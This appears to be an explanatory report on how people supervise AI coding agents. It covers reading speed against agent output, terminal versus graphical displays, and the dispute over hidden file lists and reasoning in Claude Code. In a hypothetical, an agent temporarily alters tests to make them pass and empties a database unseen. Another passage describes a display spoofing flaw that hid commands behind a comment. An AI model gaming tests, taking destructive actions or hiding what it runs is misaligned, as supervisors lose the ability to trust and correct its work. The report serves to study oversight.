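# Interfaces for human supervision of AI output at volume

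## What does a person do when supervising AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a browser or a command line. A language model chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one. Supervising an agent means setting its task, keeping track of its work, stepping in where necessary and deciding at the end whether to accept the result. The same person usually does all of this. Agents now write more text and code, and log more activity, than their supervisors can read, so supervisors depend on an interface, the displays and controls between person and agent, to show them the important parts.

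Software developers have gone furthest in supervising AI agents. They can also check an agent's work unusually well, because they have automated tests, exact records of every change to a file and a long-standing habit of reviewing one another's code. People whose agents compare insurance offers or draft grant applications have far fewer ways to check the work, so lessons from coding may not apply to them.

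### One task, from request to accepted result

Suppose a developer maintains the code for an online shop, and two tests for discounts have started to fail. Tests are small programs that check whether the shop's software gives the right answers. The developer opens a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, in the folder that holds the code and types "fix the failing tests".

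Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the same request as its example. The agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. Each of these is a tool call, a single action an agent takes through software. Nobody lays out the sequence beforehand. If the second test run also fails, the agent repeats the cycle, and on a larger task it can chain dozens of actions.

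Unlike agents, chat assistants respond only with text, which users must apply themselves, as Anthropic points out in its glossary for the product. A developer who pastes a suggested fix into a file has at least had every changed line on the screen, whereas an agent changes the files directly, whether or not anyone looks at the changes.

A session is one continuous run of one agent on a task, with its own history. OpenAI calls it a thread. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result from the session in a text file on the developer's machine. Such a record is called a trace, and it contains the agent's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results in sequence. The trace of even a small repair can include the contents of several files and many pages of test output, most of which the developer has no reason to read.

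The developer can watch the session in a terminal, a window that shows commands and their results as lines of text, with new lines pushing old ones up and out of sight. Or the developer can use a graphical interface, where windows, panels, buttons and diagrams can sit side by side. OpenAI's *Codex app features* shows one with projects in a sidebar and threads in the main pane. Anthropic notes that Claude Code runs the same loop of steps in every interface, and that only how the user sees and interacts with it changes. So if the developer does better with one interface than another, the agent's way of working isn't the reason.

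Partway through a task, the agent may reach a step with consequences, such as installing a software package. Depending on the settings, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve or refuse that action. In Claude Code's manual mode, these prompts appear before file edits and commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access on the machine, with a policy for when it must stop and ask for approval.

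Finally, the agent reports that it has corrected a rounding step and that all tests pass. The developer opens the diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from each file. If other people work on the same code, the change becomes a pull request, a proposal to be reviewed before the change joins the main code. Someone reads it, perhaps asks for changes, and accepts it.

The code may still be wrong even though the tests pass. Perhaps the new rounding step is right for euros but wrong for yen, and no test covers yen. That would be a silent defect, an error in finished work that no test, warning or crash reveals. A reader is unlikely to find it without knowing how the shop should charge its Japanese customers.

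### Reading, following and controlling

The supervisor in this example uses three abilities, and an interface can help or hinder each of them. *Reading* means understanding what the agent has written, whether that is code, a report or a log. *Following* means knowing, while the agent works, what it is doing, how far it has got and whether anything needs attention. *Controlling* means being able to stop the agent, redirect it, refuse an action, undo a step or reject the result. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

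Suppose the developer starts the session, goes to lunch and comes back to a clear twelve-line diff. The developer reads every line carefully, but the diff doesn't show how the agent produced the change. The agent may have altered the tests so that they would pass, then put them back, and along the way run a script that emptied a database. A diff lists only the net changes to files, so it would show neither the temporary edits to the tests nor the emptied database. The developer has reviewed the result without following the work, and can now only accept the change or send it back.

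A second developer keeps the session open on a spare screen, with a status line that changes from "searching" to "editing" to "running tests". This developer can tell at any moment which stage the agent has reached without having read any code, but the status line doesn't show whether the agent has understood the shop's discount rule.

A person can control an agent without following its work or reading its output. In Claude Code, pressing Escape immediately stops the agent and cancels the running tool call. But the person needs to follow the work to know when to press it, and to read enough to know what went wrong before they can give a useful new instruction. Similarly, a permission prompt lets the developer decide whether a command runs, but the reason for the command may be a hundred lines further up the terminal.

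Sometimes a person also understands what the agent is doing but cannot undo it. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can go back to an earlier state. Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed services. If the agent has emailed a test message to the shop's real customers, the developer cannot take it back, even if they saw the command run.

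Designing an interface to support one of these abilities can make another harder. A full log lets the developer read everything but makes it hard to see where the work stands, while a one-word status makes that clear but gives almost no detail. Steering, which means redirecting an agent while it works, requires some of all three abilities.

### Ideas from the study of automation

Pilots and power-station operators were supervising machines decades before coding agents existed, and people now apply several ideas from research on their work to AI.

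The broadest term for this work is supervisory control, associated above all with Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) use the term for people who set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

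They divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene, learn. The cycle fits the shop fairly well. The developer decides what to ask for, types the request, watches, interrupts if the agent goes wrong, and afterwards perhaps adds a line about yen to the standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. Sheridan's *Automation* gives a slightly longer list, with diagnosing a problem as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful here because a developer who has followed the work but not read it will get stuck at diagnosis.

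Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in such a system at once. They wrote that the system would therefore ideally provide the information needed for a decision and no more, present it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions that may require attention, and suggest possible actions. Designers of agent interfaces still work from roughly this list.

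A good monitor has situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the shop, the developer might see that the agent has opened the file that handles refunds, realise that refunds have nothing to do with the failing tests, and expect an unwanted edit there within a minute. A scrolling terminal can show the developer that the file is open without helping them understand why that matters or predict what comes next. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply older research on automation to AI agents. They argue that situation awareness declines as people turn from active participants into passive processors of information.

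The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why the passive role is so hard. The irony in the title of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, is that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable still leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Two jobs remain, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both:

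- Skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner, and at the moment when something unusual has gone wrong.
- Knowledge of the current state takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called in suddenly to rescue an automatic plant has no such half hour.
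- Nobody can keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not cure this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge also asks by what standard an operator can check a computer's decisions if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. She answers that the operator can only judge in a general way whether the decisions look acceptable.

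Not all of this transfers to coding. Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and aircraft, where a failure may leave seconds to react. In most coding sessions, the developer can take time to think, and the code doesn't change in the meantime. The points about skill and background knowledge transfer better. A developer who did not write the discount code has to understand it before judging a change, and one who has stopped writing code may find that harder each year.

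Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain that it arises when a person has several things to do and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who answers email while the agent works is in this position. A related problem is automation bias, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Some relaxation is sensible, because checking every step of a reliable agent would take more time than the agent saves. A supervisor wants calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its reliability justifies.

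### From single suggestions to several agents

The first widely used AI coding assistants were autocomplete tools. The software suggested the rest of a line, and the developer either accepted it or kept typing. Reading, following and controlling all happened in one quick step, so there was little reason to treat them as separate tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar change for AI in general. Oversight once meant checking a single output, such as a risk score, that was either correct or incorrect. With generated text and code, the person has to judge open-ended work that often has no one right answer. With agents, the person also has to judge the intermediate steps, because an agent can delete a file or expose private data while producing a result that looks fine.

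Many developers now run several sessions at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three sessions. One builds a feature for the visible part of a website, one repairs a bug on the server, and one writes tests. The server session stops to ask a question while the other two carry on. Then the website session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme. The paper divides the extra work into *coordination*, which covers splitting up tasks and deciding which depends on which, and *monitoring*, which covers noticing that a session has finished, failed, stalled or asked for something. Both ideas come from supervisory control. For monitoring, Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a dashboard that shows the state of several sessions together, including which need the user's input.

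The user can also hand over coordination to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and reports on it to the user. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature, still experimental and off by default, in which several centrally managed sessions share a task list and message each other. Another Claude Code feature splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, which are helper agents working inside the main session. Each subagent opens its own pull request, so a single request can leave the developer with up to 30 pull requests to review.

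When a developer works through an orchestrator, much of what they read is a summary of other agents' work. Sheridan and Hennessy foresaw such a go-between, which they called "an honest and trustworthy broker", but thought supervisors should also have a more direct route to the details. The shop's developer needs those details when one agent changes how the database stores prices and another writes an invoice page that expects the old format, because each diff looks right on its own. Mitchell and colleagues identify this kind of failure, in which one agent does not pass on information another needs, as a particular risk of systems with an orchestrator.

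Software is also taking over some of the approving. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, which replaces most permission prompts. Codex has a comparable option, which OpenAI calls automatic approval review. A developer who works this way may see nothing of the discount repair until they open the diff.

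## How much of what agents write can a person read?

Coding agents write about six to nine times as fast as most adults read. A person supervising one agent can catch up on some of the reading while the agent waits for its next instruction, but a person supervising several at once has to leave most of the text unread.

### Reading speed and writing speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. Many textbooks give 300 words a minute as normal, a figure that comes partly from early tests that used short, easy passages.

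Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, a token of English is about three-quarters of a word, so a reading speed of 238 words a minute is about 5.3 tokens a second.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 43 developers, including the researchers themselves, who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The logs cover 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. The median output speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, including the delay before the model starts to write and the time it spends on hidden reasoning. Once Codex had finished reasoning, it wrote at a median of 61.3 tokens a second. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher speed for GPT-5 models, about 99 tokens a second. *TraceLab*'s figures are more useful here because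 they measure how fast text arrived during real work.

How much text there is to read depends on the request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user prompt set off about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. Long and colleagues cite the study for a larger figure, 12 actions and 3,200 words per task, but that figure describes only sessions in which a model judged from the transcript that the user was an expert. Reading that much would take more than 13 minutes. Novices' prompts set off about five actions and 600 words, which would take two and a half minutes to read. The people best equipped to judge an agent's work therefore get the most text per prompt.

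The typical request is much shorter than the average, though. In the TraceLab data, the median request kept the agent busy for 38 seconds, while the average was 4.3 minutes because a minority ran far longer. The agent spent 29 of those 38 seconds writing. At 40 tokens a second, it would produce text that takes less than four minutes to read. Anthropic's data are similarly skewed, with the agent averaging more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions. Anthropic's study also leaves out automated runs, in which a program starts Claude Code and there may be nobody reading.

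### The readable share

A simple formula estimates how much of the agents' output a person could read as it appears:

readable share = r / (N × d × g)

Here *r* is the person's reading speed, *N* is the number of agents, *d* is the share of time each agent spends writing, and *g* is each agent's writing speed. The denominator is the number of tokens all the agents together produce per second.

If a developer runs three agents and each writes half the time at 40 tokens a second, together they produce an average of 60 tokens a second. The developer can read only 5.3 tokens a second, or about 9% of the output, even if they do nothing else.

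In TraceLab, agents produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, including time spent running tools. That is about 19 tokens a second for each working agent, close to the example's assumption of 20.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. Each row of this table changes the values shown and keeps the others the same.

| Change to the example | New values | Readable share |
|---|---|---|
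| None | r = 5.3, N = 3, d = 0.5, g = 40 | 9% |
| One agent | N = 1 | 26% |
| Hidden reasoning left out | g = 24 | 15% |
| Tool results included | g = 100 to 177 | 2–4% |
| Difficult prose | r = 4.0 | 7% |
| Skimming | r = 10 | 17% |
| Agents often wait for the person | d = 0.145 | 30% |
| One agent that often waits | N = 1, d = 0.145 | 91% |

### Which text counts

Users never see some of the tokens that agents produce. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that a model's output includes its thinking and tool calls as well as the text meant for the user. In the TraceLab data, reasoning made up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million tokens that Codex produced, or 41%, and the logs contain it only in encrypted form. If the same proportion holds for all three agents in the example, excluding reasoning raises the share a person can read from 9% to 15%.

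The developer doesn't learn any more in that case, because there is just less on the screen. Anthropic has also turned off summaries of Claude's thinking by default in interactive sessions, though users can turn them back on. A display can leave out text that people were using to steer the agent. When Claude Code stopped listing the files it read, one user objected on Hacker News that they had often used the list to tell when to interrupt and supply missing context. The product's lead, who posts as bcherny, replied that the full paths were still available in verbose mode, with further detail behind a keyboard shortcut.

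The formula also leaves out the file contents and command results in the trace, which are usually longer than what the agent writes. In TraceLab, each step added an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens to the session's history, while the model wrote about 690 tokens per step in Claude Code and 415 in Codex. A developer who tried to read the full traces of three busy agents would get through about 2 to 4% of them.

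Much of this text doesn't need reading, so 9% of the output might be enough if the developer can find the right 9%. In the online shop, the important line might be one where the agent says it assumed all prices have two decimal places. That assumption is wrong for yen, but the line looks like any other progress message.

Agents could also write less. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that people whose agents produced shorter code with fewer comments understood that code better. This is a correlation, and people with a clearer idea of what they wanted may have ended up with shorter code.

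### How fast people read code

People probably read most of what agents produce more slowly than 238 words a minute. Brysbaert's studies used prose, and people read difficult prose more slowly. In one experiment he describes, participants read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182.

Code seems to be harder still. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which programmers' eyes stopped more often on source code than readers' eyes do on simple prose. Su and colleagues slowed code to between three and five tokens a second so that people could follow it as it appeared on the screen, and participants in two pilot studies found this comfortable. But the programs were short enough to fit on one screen, and following code is easier than checking it. In the review experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*,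 Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines. A reviewer who used all of that time would cover about eight lines a minute.

People also read more slowly when nobody is watching them. In a study Brysbaert describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory, while another group took 69 minutes at home and understood it no better. In a different study, researchers asked readers after some sentences whether their minds had wandered, and the readers said yes 36 to 42% of the time. A developer with three agents and an open inbox probably reads more like the students at home.

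Few developers read code from top to bottom. Su and colleagues cite research in which expert programmers moved around the code and paid more attention to the line that names a method and its inputs than to the code inside the method. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) describes an early study in which developers who had to change a program skimmed the code and scanned it in a disorderly way.

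People can cover more text by skimming. One researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. At 450 words a minute, the developer in the example could cover about 17% of the output. However, Brysbaert doubts that people have a separate skimming speed and finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning.

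Scanning works when the developer knows what to look for, such as the word "error" or the name of the file that handles refunds. It is much less useful for noticing that something is missing, such as a rule for yen.

### Waiting for the person

The 9% applies while all three agents are busy, but agents spend most of their time waiting. In TraceLab, agents spent 92% of session time waiting for their users. Much of this came from sessions that people had left open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at an hour, waiting still took up 64% of the time and writing 14.5%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found that the 35,037 sessions in a day's records from a commercial coding agent were idle for far longer than they ran.

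With *d* at 0.145, a developer with one agent could read 91% of its output by using the pauses. People probably spent some of the waiting time in the logs reading. But the median wait for a person was only 1.4 minutes, while the average prompt in Anthropic's data produced enough text to take ten minutes to read. The comparison is rough because the two datasets describe different users, but it suggests that people often reply without having read everything.

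A developer can always read everything the agents write by making them wait, but the work then takes longer. At 238 words a minute, one person would need about 9,800 hours to read everything the agents in TraceLab wrote in their 2,783 hours of work, including their hidden reasoning if it were visible. A team that read it all would lose much of the speed it started using agents to gain. Running more agents makes the delay worse, because the others also wait while the developer reads one agent's work.

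### What people do in practice

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers at a large company in the Philippines use a coding agent called Cline. Their experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten. Each engineer used the same prewritten prompt to produce a script that searches a folder of Excel files for one with a "dashboard" sheet, then copies its data into a new workbook. They had no time limit and could scroll back through the conversation. Afterwards they answered questions about the session without being able to look at it again.

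The four engineers paid less attention as the task went on. At the start, three checked the files in the folder before sending the prompt, and three read Cline's plan carefully, going back over the conversation as they read. Once Cline began writing and running code, two looked away from the laptop until Cline produced a result or asked a question. At the end, the engineers mostly checked whether the Excel file looked right, and left the code alone if it did. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

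This is weak evidence that they supervised badly, because the sample was tiny, the task was small, and a person can judge a script without counting its functions. Opening the finished workbook was a sensible check. One engineer found inconsistencies that way and gave Cline clearer instructions until the result was right. But the check covers only the files in that folder, and only two of the four could analyse the code well enough to feel confident that it would handle unusual cases.

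In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers had up to two hours and 15 minutes to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot. The researchers coded the screen recordings by activity and asked the developers to explain their work. The four who did well on both the automated tests and the explanations spent about 25% of the session watching the agent work and 1.5% looking through source code. They would also have seen some code while watching edits or reviewing changes, which the researchers counted separately from looking through source code.

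One developer passed 112 of the 136 tests and scored zero for understanding. "I didn't really look at any files," the developer said. Another watched the agent for 38% of the session and explained the work well, but passed only 31 tests. The five developers with the better explanations spent 16 percentage points more of their time watching than the other five. Ten people are too few to show that watching helped them understand, and we can't tell from a recording whether someone with the agent's window open was paying attention to it.

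People do look closely when there is less to read. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. Some passages were labelled as AI-written, though people had written all of the code. The reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but their eye movements showed no change in how thoroughly they read. They also had only one file to review at a time and an eye tracker in front of them.

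Catalan and colleagues suspect that Cline lost its users' attention partly because it communicated only in text, and they suggest adding diagrams and speech. They didn't test another display, so the engineers may instead have looked away because the task was easy and seemed to be going well.

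## How do plain text, terminals and graphical pages differ for the reader?

Catalan and colleagues suspected that Cline lost its users' attention because its display was all text. De Masi (2026) argues almost the opposite in *Terminal Is All You Need*, saying that coding agents have done well in terminals because a stream of text suits both the agent and the person in charge of it. This is a workshop position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

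### The case for the terminal

De Masi notes that Claude Code, Codex and the agent in Cursor, a graphical code editor, all centre on sequential text, even though they come from competing companies. Cursor's agent works through a text channel inside the editor's window. De Masi attributes the shared focus on text to three properties that terminals have by default and that other displays have only if someone designs them in.

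*Representational compatibility* means that the agent and the interface handle the same kind of material. A language model and a terminal both take in and produce text. To move a file, the agent writes a command and gets the result back as text. An agent that operates a graphical program has to interpret a picture of the screen, find the right button and click it. De Masi cites a benchmark from a 2024 paper on which the best such agent completed 12.24% of tasks and people completed 72.36%. Those scores don't measure how well agents use graphical programs now.

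The other evidence for compatibility also concerns how well agents perform. In a study De Masi cites, agents did 10.7 percentage points better on a set of coding problems with a purpose-built text interface than with the ordinary Linux command line, which is also text. The person also doesn't have to look at the interface the agent works through. Claude Code runs the same loop of steps everywhere, so an agent can issue text commands while its user follows the work in a window full of panels. Compatibility is a good reason to give agents a command line, but it isn't evidence about what people should read.

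*Transparency* is more relevant to the reader's problem. A terminal shows the agent's explanations and actions, the history of both, and its requests for approval in a single stream. In De Masi's example, an agent reads a login file, reports a missing check on line 42, shows the two lines it would add and asks whether to apply them. The reason appears just above the proposed change. De Masi argues that when an agent operates a graphical program, the user can watch it click but can't easily inspect or reproduce what it did unless the designers add a log or on-screen notes.

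That example is about ten lines long, but in a longer session the reader may have to scroll back several screens to find the explanation.

*Low barriers to participation* are new to terminals, where users used to have to type exact commands. To find the large Python files in a folder, a user had to remember something like `find . -name "*.py" -size +1M`. Now they can ask for all Python files larger than one megabyte. De Masi argues that plain language closes the *gulf of execution*, a term from the study of interfaces for the distance between what a person intends and the actions available to them.

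The same research describes a *gulf of evaluation* between the state of a system and what the person perceives of it. Plain-language requests don't close this gulf. A shop owner can ask an agent in plain English to reorganise the database, but still has to judge the list of database commands it returns. Plain-language input also gives terminals no advantage over graphical programs, because a text box in a graphical program accepts it just as well.

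Claude Code began as a throwaway terminal prototype because its creator, Boris Cherny (who posts as bcherny), didn't want to bother making a graphical interface, according to Alastair's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with him. The products may also look alike because competitors copied one that sold. If so, the resemblance is weaker evidence for terminals than if each company had chosen them independently.

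Transparency is the part of De Masi's case that matters most to a supervisor, and it depends on what the stream shows. De Masi acknowledges that the argument comes mainly from software development, and that tasks involving spatial reasoning, visual design or multimedia need displays that text alone can't provide.

### What a scrolling stream does badly

A terminal arranges everything by time, which works well for one task whose steps follow from each other but less well when the reader wants another order.

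In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, Sverker Janson mentions having seven agent terminals open at once. Janson's colleague Laurynas Adomaitis accepts that people work this way and get results, but objects that "it visualizes nothing". Seven separate terminals don't show where each agent is in its work or how the tasks relate. Adomaitis has explored displays modelled on strategy games, in which agents have positions in space and the user can group, stop and start them. This is the opinion of two experienced users, and the article reports no test of these displays.

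Finding earlier output is awkward too, because new lines keep arriving while the reader looks. Anthropic's *Fullscreen rendering* describes some terminals where the view can jump to the top of the history while Claude is working. A developer who has scrolled up to find out why the agent opened the refunds file must start looking again after such a jump.

Comparing outputs in a stream is hard for a similar reason. If two agents each propose a repair to the shop's discount rule, the developer will want to see them side by side. In a stream, one appears below the other, perhaps with pages of test output in between, so the developer has to remember the first while reading the second.

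Layout changes are hard to judge from a text diff. If an agent moves the shop's "buy" button, the diff shows a changed number in a style file, and the reader needs a picture of the page to see that the button now covers the price. Terminals also limit how words are presented. In defending Claude Code's design, bcherny listed a single font size, uneven support for colour, little space and, in some terminals, very slow drawing. Several programmers disputed the last point and blamed Claude Code's own display software.

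Graphical displays can get around these limits. Panels show two things at once, such as the conversation and the diff. Links lead from a summary to the detail behind it. Folding replaces several lines with one that the user can open. Position can also carry meaning, for example by putting every session waiting for an answer in the same column. All of these methods save reading by hiding something, so the reader depends on whoever decided what to hide.

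Leaving text out of the display can create a security problem. Claude Code used to shorten some commands in its history, including multi-line commands that began with a comment, which is a note the computer ignores. The user could therefore see a reassuring comment instead of the commands below it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes the April fix as closing a "UI-spoofing vector", meaning a way to deceive the user through the display. Another release that spring fixed a permission prompt that offered only to allow reading from a folder, although the request also contained another command.

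Links carry a similar risk, because the words on a link may not match its destination. In November 2026, Anthropic changed its extension for the VS Code editor so that certain links in Claude's replies, such as those to sign-in pages, appear as plain text with the full address. A week earlier, it had changed the list of recently blocked actions so that users can no longer approve an action they can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window too short to show the whole request.

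That rule would make sense in any display, and the line between terminals and graphical interfaces has blurred anyway. *Fullscreen rendering* describes a version of Claude Code that stays inside the terminal but keeps the typing box fixed at the bottom, responds to the mouse and opens folded results with a click. A panel beside the conversation can show file changes as they accumulate. If the user scrolls up, the view stays where it is, and a button shows the number of new messages below. Many people who first used Claude Code on or after 6 May 2026 get this version by default.

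They also prevent the terminal's own search from finding text in the conversation, because the conversation is no longer ordinary terminal text. Anthropic provides a separate search and a key that writes the whole history back into the terminal, with every folded result opened.

A plain text stream works better for people who use a screen reader, which is software that reads the contents of a screen aloud, because boxes, animations and text that redraws itself are hard to follow by ear. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with a screen reader* describes a mode that removes them. Each message starts with a label such as "you:" or "tool error:", tables become short sentences that pair each heading with its value, and menus become numbered lists. The terminal bell rings when Claude finishes a reply or needs permission. Consistent labels help someone who listens to the output, but a fixed position for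 urgent items doesn't, because they can't glance at a corner of the screen.

All of the points above are inferred from how the displays work. None of the studies of coding agents described so far had people supervise the same task through both a terminal and a graphical interface. De Masi proposes such an experiment but does not run it. Each participant would oversee the same task through both "a transparent text stream" and "an opaque GUI replay", and researchers would measure how well trust matched reliability, how accurately people intervened and how the task turned out.

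As described, the experiment would change both the format and how much the display reveals. If people did better with the text, either change might be the cause, and few people doubt that a transparent display beats an opaque one. A more informative version would show the same commands, explanations and results in both displays and change only the arrangement.

### The dispute over folded file names

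Early in 2026, many Claude Code users noticed that the terminal no longer listed the files the agent had read. It showed counts instead, such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern". It isn't clear from the release notes when this started. The 27 January entry mentions "collapsed read/search groups" only in a note that their wording will change from "Reading" to "Read" once a step is complete.

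In February, bcherny explained the reasons for Claude Code's new display on Hacker News. When Claude Code launched a year earlier, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained of being overwhelmed by output. Anthropic responded with progressive disclosure, showing a short version first and more on request. Staff used the new display for over a month before its release. bcherny said most users preferred it but conceded that it "missed the mark" for some.

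One objection, already mentioned, was that people used the file list to judge when to interrupt and supply missing context. Others in the same discussion said more specifically what they used the file names for.

Several people asked what use a count of files was. In the online shop, "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent has opened the discount rules or the refunds. In reply, bcherny said the line gives some idea of what the model is doing, and that Anthropic might hide more as models improve, "but I don't think we're there yet".

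A chief technology officer wanted to see the file names for only about three seconds, to check that Claude was looking in the right place. In a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names may belong to quite different parts of the business, and an agent can easily start in the wrong one. Once the user had seen that Claude was in the right place, they moved on to another task, often in another session. A quick look can therefore be enough to follow an agent, and the best time for it is early, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

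Another user missed being able to see the agent's reasoning. The agent would often say that it had to look at several things to understand a problem, then carry on without looking at them. When the reasoning was visible, the user caught these lapses and sent the agent back. The user also wanted to see the names of the files, though not necessarily their contents.

A person who relied on a screen reader said the change was worse for them because they had to hear every line of the detailed view in order, while sighted users could skip most of it. The file names had given this person some information without too much output.

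Anthropic's remedy caused some confusion. File names were still available in verbose mode, but that mode had previously shown nearly everything, so people who wanted only the names kept refusing it. In hindsight, bcherny agreed that it should have had a new name. One user also found that the keyboard shortcut for more detail covered only the last four messages. In reply, bcherny promised to try 10 to 20, and explained that drawing more at once made slow terminals stutter.

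On 17 February, a new release began to show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while a step was running. That comes close to what the chief technology officer had asked for. But the name disappears when the step ends, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a hobbyist's page offering a modification that keeps it. The modification adds the three file names after "Read 3 files" in the finished line. Without it, a developer who looked away while the step was running, or who reads the history afterwards, sees only the number.

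In April, Anthropic separated the detailed view from a much shorter one called focus view. Focus view shows the user's last request, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the number of lines changed, and the final answer. Claude also writes more self-contained summaries in this view, because the user sees only its last message. Normally, the interface changes only what the user sees, not what the agent writes.

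Claude Code also leaves out summaries of the model's reasoning by default. According to bcherny, most people don't look at them, and omitting them makes the tool respond faster. Some people evidently did look at them. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report, describes developers at workshops in London who felt pushed out of programming and pointed to the missing text.

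Anthropic's general argument is still reasonable. Cat Wu, who leads the product team for Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison that users of the first version had to watch every small step closely. Wu read each permission prompt carefully and often refused. A line of output that led to a correction every few minutes in early 2025 may lead to one a week with a better model, and at some point it isn't worth the screen space. But people who no longer see the line can't tell when it would have led them to step in.

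Graphical programs can lose the same information. In a Cursor forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported that a label showed the file name during reading and then shrank to "Read". Cursor's staff suspected an add-on the user had installed, so this may have been a fault.

Neither side in the Claude Code dispute had strong evidence. The people who complained had chosen to comment, so they may not be typical, and bcherny gave no figures for the users who preferred the new display. Nobody in the discussion reported whether people interrupted the agent less often or let more mistakes through after the change.

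Still, the objection to the count seems right. A folded line has to help the reader decide whether to open it, and a file count rarely does. "Read 3 files in refunds" would also fit on one line and would give the shop's developer a reason to look.

### Plain text, Markdown and web pages

When the agent finishes, its report of what it has done can also take several forms. Plain text has only words and line breaks. Markdown adds simple marks, such as a hash sign before a heading or a dash before each item in a list. Software turns these marks into formatting, but people can still read the text if it doesn't. HTML, the language of web pages, allows columns, images, charts and tabs. With some added code, it also allows controls that respond to the reader.

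A Markdown report has a single order, so a reader who reaches the end has been shown everything. A web page can keep much of its content behind a tab that the reader never opens. Changes between versions are also easier to check in Markdown, because a diff mostly shows changed sentences, while a diff of two web pages mixes them with changes to colours and spacing. But a web page can show things that Markdown can't, such as the moved "buy" button in place on the shop's front page.

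*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) found that raters usually preferred web pages to text answers. It tested a system, built at Google, that answers each question with a web page made for that question. The test used 92 of 100 prompts taken from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Raters saw pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the one they preferred, or neither. They preferred the generated page to a Markdown answer 82.8% of the time, and to plain text 97% of the time. On a separate set of prompts that asked for information, they preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time.

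Simple formatting accounts for nearly half of the generated pages' gain over plain text. On the study's overall rating scale, Markdown scored 264 points above plain text, and the generated pages scored 298.5 points above Markdown. Pages made by human web developers beat the generated ones in 50% of comparisons and lost in 35.3%.

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 100 questions written by an AI model. Their system plans an interface, builds several versions, scores them and improves the best one for up to five rounds. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. In a further test, 76 people each brought five questions they would normally ask a chatbot and compared the answers themselves.

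| What raters compared with a generated page | Preferred the page | Preferred the other answer | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (Leviathan and colleagues) | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Markdown (Leviathan and colleagues) | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
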